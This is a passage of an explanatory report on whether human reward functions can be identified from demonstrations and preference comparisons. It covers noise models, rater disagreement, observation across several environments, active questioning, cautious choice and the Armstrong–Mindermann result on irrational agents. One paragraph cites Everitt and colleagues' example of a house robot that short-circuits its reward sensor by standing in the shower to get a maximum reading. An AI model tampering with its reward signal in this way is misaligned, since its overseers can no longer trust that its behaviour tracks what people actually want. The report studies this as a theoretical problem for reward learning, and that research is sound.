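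Two people can rank three outcomes in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer the best one. If their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, each might pick the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time, while the first person picks the best over the middle 99.99% of the time and the second only 62% of the time. How far apart the outcomes are in value (cardinal information) can be inferred from these error rates, whereas error-free choices would show only their order (ordinal information).

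Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies "very heavily" on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If a rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time, however unequal the options, the error rate contains no information about how much better one option is. Even a small change to the noise model can matter. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution, as in another common model of choice, the first person's frequencies of 73% and 99.99% imply that the best outcome is worth about 7 times the middle one, rather than 10 times. A gamble with a 1/8 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst is then worth 0.87 instead of 1.25, which makes it worse than a certain 1 rather than better. Repeated choices between the worst and best outcomes could in principle show which model is right, but this would take roughly a hundred thousand repetitions.

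Training datasets fall far short of that. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods have no direct signal of preference strength, so they depend entirely on how the reward model generalises from one comparison to another.

Another way to learn the size of reward differences is to offer people gambles. The first person above should be indifferent between the middle outcome and a 10% chance of the best one, while the second should demand a 67% chance. This method doesn't depend on people making errors, but it assumes they value gambles by their expected reward.

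### What a rater looks for in a clip

Comparisons of fragments can distinguish some reward functions that demonstrations cannot. In the two-state world, where the agent can stay or go, demonstrators with rewards f and f′ behave identically. Suppose a rater instead compares two one-step clips, one of the agent going from x and one of it staying there. Under f, going is worth 1 more than staying, so the rater prefers the clip of going 73% of the time. Under f′, going is worth 8 less, and the rater prefers that clip 0.03% of the time.

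That prediction assumes that raters add up the reward inside each clip and ignore where the clip ends. But someone with reward f′ knows that leaving x pays off one step later, and may prefer the clip of going for that reason. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption the partial return model. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is the sum over its steps of

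V(s) − Q(s, a),

where V and Q are the values under optimal behaviour. A clip in which every action is optimal has a regret of zero. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial return model favours the first clip because only the second contains a penalty. The regret model favours the second, and Knox and colleagues expect that most readers will too.

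Unlimited comparisons based on regret provably identify the set of optimal policies, whether or not the comparisons contain errors. The most preferred clips are exactly those with zero regret. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to construct the optimal policies.

The partial return model offers no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. With either prize, error-free raters who look only at the reward in each clip rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing. Raters who judge by regret rank both risky clips above the safe one if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9.

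Tasks that can end early cause a different problem, which errors in the comparisons don't fix. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it leaves a maze. Adding 2 to each step makes staying in the maze forever the best policy, but it adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the comparisons don't change. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by allowing clips of different lengths. If each clip is only one step long, the comparisons also contain no information about the discount rate.

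Knox and colleagues use "identifiable" in a weaker sense than this report does, requiring only that the learnt reward has the right optimal policies in the environment where the comparisons were made. In the two-state world, staying in x has a regret of 0.53 and going has a regret of zero under both f and f′, so raters who judge by regret make the same choices under either reward. Their comparisons depend only on how much worse each action is than the best one, information that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also reveals. If people judge clips by regret, their comparisons are no better than such demonstrations for predicting what they would want after the dynamics change.

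To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues taught online recruits a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After dropping people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. The regret model predicted held-out preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are roughly equivalent to assigning probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% to the answers people gave.

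Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. When trained on subsets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did.

People seem to take into account where a clip leads, at least in a simple game whose rewards they have just learnt. But the regret model leaves much of their behaviour unexplained, and it assumes that they can recognise a good decision. The two preference models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance. The choice between them therefore makes no difference for language models that treat a whole answer as a single step.

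### When raters disagree

Real datasets combine the choices of many people, who may have different rewards. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A > B > C and the other half ranks them C > B > A. In a second group, half rank them B > A > C and half C > A > B. Every pair splits 50/50 in both groups, but nobody in the first has B as their favourite, and nobody in the second has A. If each rater compares only one pair, and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice, the two groups look the same even with unlimited data. Asking each rater to pick the best of all three would reveal the difference.

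Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a general version of this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. If half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever β is. They then use a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and other econometricians, which shows that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that extreme weights are rare enough, that the features vary enough, and that the options people see are unrelated to their preferences.

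For example, suppose half the raters value three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Their combined choices split evenly on every pair, as they would if all the raters were indifferent. But when choosing among all three answers with Bradley–Terry-style errors, they pick the second answer 12% of the time, while indifferent raters would pick it 33% of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied two-way comparisons from one person also reveal that person's weights, without a third option, although the number needed grows with the number of features. If the goal is only to learn how preferences are distributed in the population, two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions, according to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

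A learner may fail to find the groups even when the data are enough to identify them. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each person make a single choice between phrases. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 52% and 55% to 58% for the two opposed personalities and fell from 65% to 63% for the third. Models trained with the personality labels reached 76% and 77% for the opposed pair, so most of the gap remained.

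A 50/50 split can also arise without any lasting disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that produce such a split: people who each choose at random, two camps with fixed opposite views, and people who consider the answers tied but have to pick one. A developer might want to average out the noise in the first population, personalise the model for the second, and ask the third a better question.

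Asking the same person twice distinguishes the fixed camps from the other two populations, because people in the camps always repeat their own answer even though two different people disagree half the time. Allowing people to abstain reveals the ties. Together, the two changes make the amount of each kind of disagreement identifiable. The proof assumes that someone's second answer is independent of their first, given their underlying views, which fails if they remember what they said. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

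Developers usually fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to all raters. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, this ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. If all pairs come up equally often, B beats the other answers 70% of the time on average and A only 60%, so B gets the higher reward. Without C in the pool, A would get the higher reward, even though the raters' preferences between A and B are the same.

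Preference comparisons don't determine the average reward across people, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) and Halpern and colleagues both explain. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time. Everyone may slightly prefer A, with a reward 0.4 higher than B's. Or 68% may prefer A by 2 and 32% may prefer B by 10, which gives the same 60% but makes B's average reward about 1.8 higher. Making a strong preference for B even stronger barely changes the percentage, because a rater can at most choose B every time.

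Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this can reduce average reward. Distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward a method achieves, in the worst case among populations that fit the data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a difference of 1 changes the log-odds of a choice by η. They report that, when η is large, any method using one comparison per rater has a distortion of at least about η/2, and standard reward learning without a drift penalty has a distortion of at least about η. A larger η means raters make fewer errors, so this is the same problem as with a single rater, where choices with fewer errors contained less information about the size of reward differences.

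### Collecting information about strength

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so Kaufmann and colleagues use response times to estimate preference strength. Their method ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as one rater's choices, because some people are slower overall. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster choices. On simulated data, it matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as many comparisons, and a test with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the timing.

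Real response times also depend on the length and difficulty of the text. For language data, Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement between raters as the measure of preference strength, but people with strong opposite views produce the same low agreement as people who barely care. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to the comparisons but doesn't assume that this scale measures the raters' noise, since disagreement can come from an unclear task or from legitimate differences in preference.

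Asking people to grade how much better one option is than another may not help if the aim is only to rank the options. In the simulations of *When Less Is More* (2025), discarding the grades and keeping only which option won recovered the true ranking faster, and the advantage grew as the grades got noisier. For a developer who needs only the best answer to each prompt, using the grades may therefore be worse than ignoring them. But a ranking doesn't determine whether an agent should take an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes over a certain outcome ranked between them. A developer whose agent faces such gambles needs some measure of preference strength, even a noisy one.

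## Can more environments, better questions or cautious choice deal with the ambiguity?

Before anything broke in the two-state world, demonstrators with rewards f and f′ behaved identically, so watching either of them for longer would not have revealed which reward it had, but watching them in a different environment might. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the environments, like a psychologist who moves the walls of a maze to see what a mouse does next. They assume that the mouse is a perfect optimiser and that its reward depends only on which square it is in and stays the same from maze to maze.

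### Experiments on a perfect demonstrator

Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first is representational ambiguity, which they compare to the choice between dollars and cents. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that when rewards depend only on the state, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are the only changes that never affect behaviour. Two reward functions that differ in any other way lead to different behaviour in at least one environment. The ambiguity between them is experimental, meaning that a suitable experiment can remove it.

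No series of experiments can rule out the constant reward, so Amin and Singh only require a method to succeed when the true reward isn't constant.

In one maze, a mouse always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. It may like only x, or it may also like another square, y, though a little less, and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. Suppose y is now 4 steps away and x is 11, and the mouse settles in y. If its discount factor is 0.9 and the other squares are worth nothing, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

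An experimenter with complete control over the dynamics needs very few experiments. The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament to find the best state. The states are paired up, and in each pair one action keeps the agent in its current state while the other moves it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. A single experiment can test all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

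In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α. The choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than the gamble. By adjusting α after each experiment, the experimenter can halve the range of possible values for every state at once. With 100 states, about 24 experiments determine every reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the worst and best rewards.

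Some environments can't be built, such as a maze in which a mouse can jump from any square to any other. For an experimenter limited to a list of possible environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward functions, however the agent responds. They prove that, with somewhat more experiments, this rule does almost as well as the best possible plan.

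One test of the approach used 10 × 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. For comparison, the rewards were also inferred from one maze at a time, using 100 different mazes and ten settings of a standard heuristic. Even the best attempt was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

### Two environments can be enough

Because a noisy demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one, the observer may need only two environments.

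In the original two-state world, with λ = 1, the rewards that explain the noisy demonstrator's behavior have the form f + v(s) − 0.9v(s′), where s′ is the next state and v(x) and v(y) can be any two numbers. Suppose the observer also sees the demonstrator after the fault, starting from each state. Both actions in x now lead back to x, so the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. The demonstrator goes 73% of the time, and log(73/27) is 1, so the reward for going must be exactly 1 more than the reward for staying.

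For the rewards that fit the original world, this difference is 1 + 0.9(v(x) − v(y)). It equals 1 only if v(x) = v(y), in which case the shaping term adds the same constant to every reward and has no effect on behaviour. The observer can therefore rule out f′.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Each environment gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value for every state. Since the reward is the same in both environments, the observer can set the two formulas equal, which gives one linear equation for each state and action. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

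Two discount rates in a single environment can also be enough. Under f′, a perfect optimiser with a discount rate of 0.9 accepts a loss of 8 to leave x because a reward of 10 follows. With a discount rate of 0.5, that 10 would be worth only 5, so the optimiser would stay in x. An optimiser with reward f would still leave. But to use this, an observer has to find two demonstrators with the same reward function and different discount rates, and has to know both rates.

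Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test that a computer can run. The test counts the independent equations by computing the rank of a matrix built from the dynamics and discount rates. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The two-state world has four equations, one of which follows from the others, so the rank is 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues also tested 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed.

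Some ambiguity remains however many environments we observe. Suppose a farmer's state includes the weather, which she can't affect. Adding 5 to her reward for every sunny day would change nothing she does on any farm, so we can't learn from any record of her work how much she enjoys sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same is true whenever the state includes a variable that changes on its own. This gap does no harm until someone offers her a farm in a sunnier region, because her choice may then depend on how much she enjoys sunshine.

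Their economic example is a firm whose productivity rises and falls by chance. With two environments the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The reward could be identified exactly if it was assumed to be a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. That assumption rules out a manager who simply enjoys productive years, a preference that no behaviour in the model could reveal.

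Predicting behaviour in a particular new environment takes less information than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with demonstrations in two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third if and only if demonstrations in the third would not narrow the reward further. In a gridworld with random wind, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to compute the best policy for other patterns, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

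All these recovery results assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it does, going from x and landing in x has its own reward, which the original environment doesn't determine. Seeing the fault lets the observer infer that reward relative to staying, up to a harmless strict shaping. But if going later starts to fail in y as well, this adds another transition whose reward the observer has had no chance to infer. So with rewards of this kind, the observer needs to see the transitions that will matter, and two environments may not contain them.

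### Environments that are nearly the same

The rank test gives the same result whether a fault happens always or 1% of the time. With the rare fault, the noisy demonstrator goes from x about 63% of the time under f and 62% under f′. An observer who knew these frequencies exactly could recover the reward, but telling 63% from 62% takes several thousand observed choices. When going always fails, the frequencies are 73% and 0.03%, and a few choices are enough to tell them apart.

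Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which learning from two environments leads to the opposite of the true reward. The demonstrator likes one of two states. In the first environment, chance alone determines the next state. In the second, one action slightly affects the next state, but only when taken in one of the states. A reward that penalises the state the demonstrator likes fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. The two environments pass the rank test however slight the action's effect is. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect, a learner with the inferred reward tries to avoid the state the demonstrator likes.

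One proposal is to measure how different two environments are by an angle. Leaving constants aside, the rewards that fit the original two-state world form a line, and those that fit a second environment form another line that crosses it at the true reward. With limited data, each line widens into a band. If the lines cross at a wide angle, the bands overlap only near the true reward. If the lines are almost parallel, the overlap is long, and a learner may pick a reward far from the true one.

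With more states, each line becomes a higher-dimensional space, and a pair of such spaces has several angles between them, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second smallest determines how well the reward transfers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the regret in any new environment by a quantity that roughly quadruples when a small second-smallest angle halves.

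The bound is far too loose to help an engineer decide how many demonstrations to collect. With two actions, a discount rate of 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, two of its factors alone multiply to about two trillion. But it covers the worst case, and experiments showed the predicted pattern. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred rewards from two experts on a windy grid, one with wind to the north and the other with wind to the east. When stronger wind made the two environments more different, the inferred rewards worked better in new environments.

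They also prove a guarantee for a learner that has seen only one environment. If rewards are bounded and the new dynamics are close enough to the old, using the learnt reward in the new environment loses little performance. Similarity between environments therefore helps a reward transfer, but it makes a second environment less useful for narrowing the reward down.

### Choosing where to watch next

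Changing the environment may be easier than collecting more demonstrations. A robotics lab can alter the weight of an object in minutes, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses the environment for the expert's next demonstration from a fixed list.

The learner starts by going through the list in order, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices. It then asks for the next demonstration in an environment where behaviour is sensitive to the parts of the reward it knows least about.

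Villin and colleagues prove that regret across the listed environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. After the initial pass, a longer list does not slow this decline. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known λ. An expert who departs from this model adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove. An environment outside the list can add another error if its best policy depends on part of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

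In tests with 100 small mazes, choosing actively needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same regret as going through the list in turn did with 100. But the proof doesn't cover this version, which skipped the initial pass. The version with the initial pass caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The noisy expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the squares it could reach were all worth the same. A person looking for successful demonstrations would probably have discarded these.

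Villin and colleagues also ran tests with lists of ten randomly generated environments. The table gives the highest regret, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the first column, all the environments on the list differed strongly from one another. In the second, some were similar and others were not.

| Method | All very different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
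| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Initial pass, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learnt in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice made little difference when every environment on the list was informative, but it reduced regret by about a third on the mixed lists. The last two rows count against the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning, because a reward learnt in a single environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour. In these tests the benefit came from seeing several environments.

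The expert here was a simulation whose reward never changed. An observer can't assume this about people. Someone who drives differently in snow may be applying the same preferences to a slippery road, or may care more about safety because a child is in the car that day. If the recorded state leaves out the child, combining the snowy and dry demonstrations mixes two rewards, and the equations may have no solution or a wrong one.

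### Questions aimed at what the demonstrations missed

Asking the person is often easier than building another environment, but the question only helps if the remaining candidate rewards predict different answers. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to f and f′. It could ask the person to choose between two clips from the original two-state world: a round trip from x to y and back, and two steps of staying in x. The round trip is worth 1 under f and −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 under f′. The person therefore picks it 73% of the time under either reward, so the answer doesn't change the robot's probabilities.

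Now suppose the robot shows one-step clips of going from x and staying there, both from after the fault. Both end in x, so the person's answer depends only on the immediate rewards, even if they consider where a clip leads. One answer provides about half a bit of information on average, and a full bit would resolve the ambiguity. Active preference learning automates the choice of question by searching for the pair of options whose comparison should reduce uncertainty the most.

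The search starts from the robot's beliefs after the demonstrations, which may be wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider people who pay attention to only part of the task while teaching. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about the distance to a person. A standard method then infers with some confidence that this distance hardly matters, and uses its first few questions to correct the mistake.

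Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to detect which features of the task the demonstrations taught poorly, and a language model to pick out irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learnt about the well-taught features, discards what it learnt about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It is then uncertain mainly about the poorly taught features, so the usual search finds questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

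Compared with standard active learning, this starting point improved the reward of the robot's preferred trajectories in simulation by an average of 13.0% after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen task where the demonstrations did not account for either the distance to a person or whether the utensil pointed at them.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. The new starting point and the explanations each improved the inferred reward significantly, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The researchers had told the participants what the robot should care about, which let them score the results, and had given the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. The study is therefore good evidence that people can answer such questions, but it did not test whether the robot can work out what to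 ask.

Explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. If people look only at the distance to the person, their answers contain no information about how to weigh this distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

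A robot can ask only about features it represents. Alice's robot could learn whether to cross lava by asking her a single question about an imagined yard, but only if it represents lava separately from dirt.

### Acting without knowing the reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when there is no one to ask and no time to experiment, most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were true. The paper instead proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards in that set. When the aim is to find a policy, this loss is regret.

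This works well in the yard. Taking the dirt has a regret of at most 5.9, while crossing the lava could have a regret of 94, so a cautious robot goes around the lava.

In the two-state world after the fault, if f and f′ are the only two candidates, a cautious robot that has to pick one action in x and stick to it stays. It forgoes 10 if f is the true reward, but avoids losing 80 if f′ is. (If it may randomise, going one step in nine lowers its largest possible regret from 10 to 8.9.)

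Regret makes more sense than return here because demonstrations don't fix the overall level of a reward. Adding 100 to every reward in f′ gives another candidate that fits just as well, and going now has a high return under it. A robot that compared worst-case returns could choose differently because of this meaningless shift. Regret compares two policies under the same reward, so the shift cancels.

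But f and f′ are only two of the rewards that fit the data. Across all of them, going from x can be better or worse than staying by any amount, so no policy has a limit on its regret. Lazzati and Metelli therefore assume that rewards lie within fixed bounds. Suppose these are −10 and 10. Going forever could then be worth up to 100 more than staying, or up to 89 less. The cautious choice is now to go, whereas before it was to stay, even though the observer's data haven't changed. The robot's decision depends on the choice of bounds, which the demonstrations don't determine.

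Minimising the largest possible error can also give a forecast that is certain to be wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), describes a driver who is late and does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Either he always drives fast, or he speeds only when he is late. On a day when he isn't late, he would do 100 km/h under the first explanation and 50 under the second, so the cautious prediction is 75, which is off by 25 either way. That may be fine for planning a traffic light, but it would be a strange basis for judging what the driver wants.

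Lazzati and Metelli's approach shows the user how large the ambiguity is, whereas an ordinary method would return a single number with no sign of it. In a small simulation, they used six pieces of feedback to estimate how much a person called Alice preferred one way of driving along a road to another. The true difference was 0.39, but the feasible set allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82, while a reward picked arbitrarily from the set could have been wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback had not established which way of driving Alice preferred.

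The main objection to such caution is that it can paralyse a robot when the feasible set is wide. In the yard, the robot could fall back on a familiar route. After a snowfall, every route crosses something new and is disastrous under at least one candidate reward. Standing still doesn't solve the problem if some candidate penalises delay heavily. Methods that train several reward models and discount the outputs on which they disagree have a milder version of the same problem.

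Lazzati and Metelli accept part of this objection. They say some problems have no robust solution, so the user must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), they call worst-case methods potentially "overly conservative" and note that the cautious policy is generally hard to compute. They propose averaging over the feasible set instead. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for the average reward, which they derive a formula for.

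Averaging over rewards requires weighting them. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some behaviour more likely in advance, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make all the policies a demonstrator could show equally likely in advance. This is a reasonable convention for someone who knows nothing about the demonstrator, but it is still a prior, and the demonstrations cannot correct it within the feasible set.

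With only f and f′ left after the fault, a robot that averages over them goes from x if it gives f more than eight times the probability of f′. If it starts with even odds, it stays, but one question about the clips from after the fault could change that. If the person prefers the clip of going, the odds in favour of f rise by a factor of about 2,000, which is enough for the robot to go.

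## Can values be inferred when the person's rationality is unknown?

The methods described so far all assume that the observer knows how rewards lead to behaviour, whether the person acts perfectly or with noise of a known form. Economists and machine-learning researchers still mostly work this way. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey describes both fields as aiming to infer preferences on the assumption that people are rational.

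Suppose that every evening Nora sets her alarm for 6 a.m., and every morning she presses snooze until eight. She may want to get up early but lack the willpower at six, or she may enjoy dozing and set the alarm early so she can doze for longer. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a household robot should open the curtains at six if the first is right and leave them closed if the second is.

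In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps the person's reward function to their policy, and it includes their biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, which is what the person would do in every situation.

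### Explanations that fit anyone

For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. The same habits are therefore compatible with a person wanting to get up early, to sleep in, or to lose their job.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that an observer can construct from any policy without understanding the person. For Nora, the three pairs are as follows.

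| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: sets the alarm and snoozes, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for setting the alarm and for snoozing, 0 for anything else | Set the alarm and press snooze |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for setting the alarm and for snoozing, 0 for anything else | Leave the alarm off and get her up |

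In an essay on the same problem, Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which the machine presses another. Flipping the switch could be like brain surgery that stops the machine from pursuing what it wants, or it could free the machine from a constraint or change what it wants. Even someone who knows the machine's complete algorithm cannot choose among these descriptions.

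Watching the person in more environments may not help. If Nora goes on holiday, sets no alarm and gets up at six anyway, the observer can add this to the indifferent planner's list of actions, or add a reward of 1 for getting up on holiday to the greedy pair. Amin and Singh's experiments with mazes worked because the two researchers assumed the mouse was a perfect optimiser in every maze. Without assuming a link between the planners in different environments, the observer can explain any new behaviour by the planner alone.

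New environments become useful again once the observer restricts which planners are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Suppose Nora is either fully rational or short-sighted only in the mornings. In the evening, we could offer her an alarm clock without a snooze button. She should accept it if she wants to get up early and refuse it if she enjoys dozing.

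### How much a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot that can't identify Nora's reward can't, in general, find a policy that does reasonably well under every possible reward. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which considers agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

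The theorem applies when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any true reward and any pattern of corruption are possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

Suppose the best policy in a ten-step task earns a total true reward of 9 and the worst earns 1. In a mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 minus its original value, but the corruption also changes so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent therefore can't tell which world it is in. A policy that earns g in the original world earns 10 − g in the mirror world, where the best possible total is also 9. Its regrets in the two worlds are 9 − g and g − 1, which sum to 8, so any policy has a regret of at least 4 in one of them.

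Armstrong and Mindermann treat Nora's behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would be best for her. If her planner, the process that turns her reward into behaviour, could be anything, her behaviour is compatible with any reward. Whatever the robot does, there is then some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

The bound describes the worst case without showing that the worst reward is likely. It also assumes that every kind of corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues get more positive results by assuming that some states are safe, such as a lab where the designers have checked the sensors, and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. A similar assumption about people might be that they are reliable in some easy decisions, such as choosing between £10 and £20.

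### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. A simplicity prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit.

A short program can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit because they add little to the policy. The indifferent pair, for instance, adds only an instruction to ignore the reward.

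A reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about which behaviour is biased, probably needs many more bits. Suppose the shortest program for Nora's policy is a billion bits long, the indifferent pair adds 100 bits, and the reasonable pair adds 10,000. The indifferent pair is then 2^9,900 times as probable as the reasonable pair under the prior, and no observation can change these odds.

It is also hard to distinguish a planner-reward pair from its reverse by simplicity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. For example, if the reasonable explanation is that Nora loves her children and mostly acts accordingly, the reverse is that she hates them and nearly always fails to act on it.

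These claims don't all have the same standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some planner links any reward to any policy | Theorem |
| If every reward is possible, every policy risks at least half the maximum regret | Theorem, from Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Reversing the planner and the reward barely changes complexity | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
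| The reasonable pair is not among the simplest that fit | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

A language counts as reasonable if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate pair, or reversing it, adds at most c bits, where c is small. The two proofs are short under this definition, so the substantive claim is that ordinary languages meet it. This is plausible, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a simple loop in most of them.

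But the result depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a language could use the single character "0" to stand for the reasonable pair. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In ordinary prediction, enough data can outweigh it, because wrong hypotheses keep making errors. Compatible pairs always make the same predictions, so the choice of language can determine which one is selected.

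### The weakest step

The main evidence for the conjecture is that human judgements about bias are complicated. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this anchoring bias is in each situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person who hears a new argument. They also note that philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour.

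Commenters discussing the paper on a forum have challenged this step. Human behaviour is very complex, so a reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the simplest one that fits. The shortest program that reproduces all of Nora's behaviour may work by simulating something like her actual desires and ways of thinking. If so, the indifferent pair has no real advantage, because the shortest description of its policy would already include the reasonable pair.

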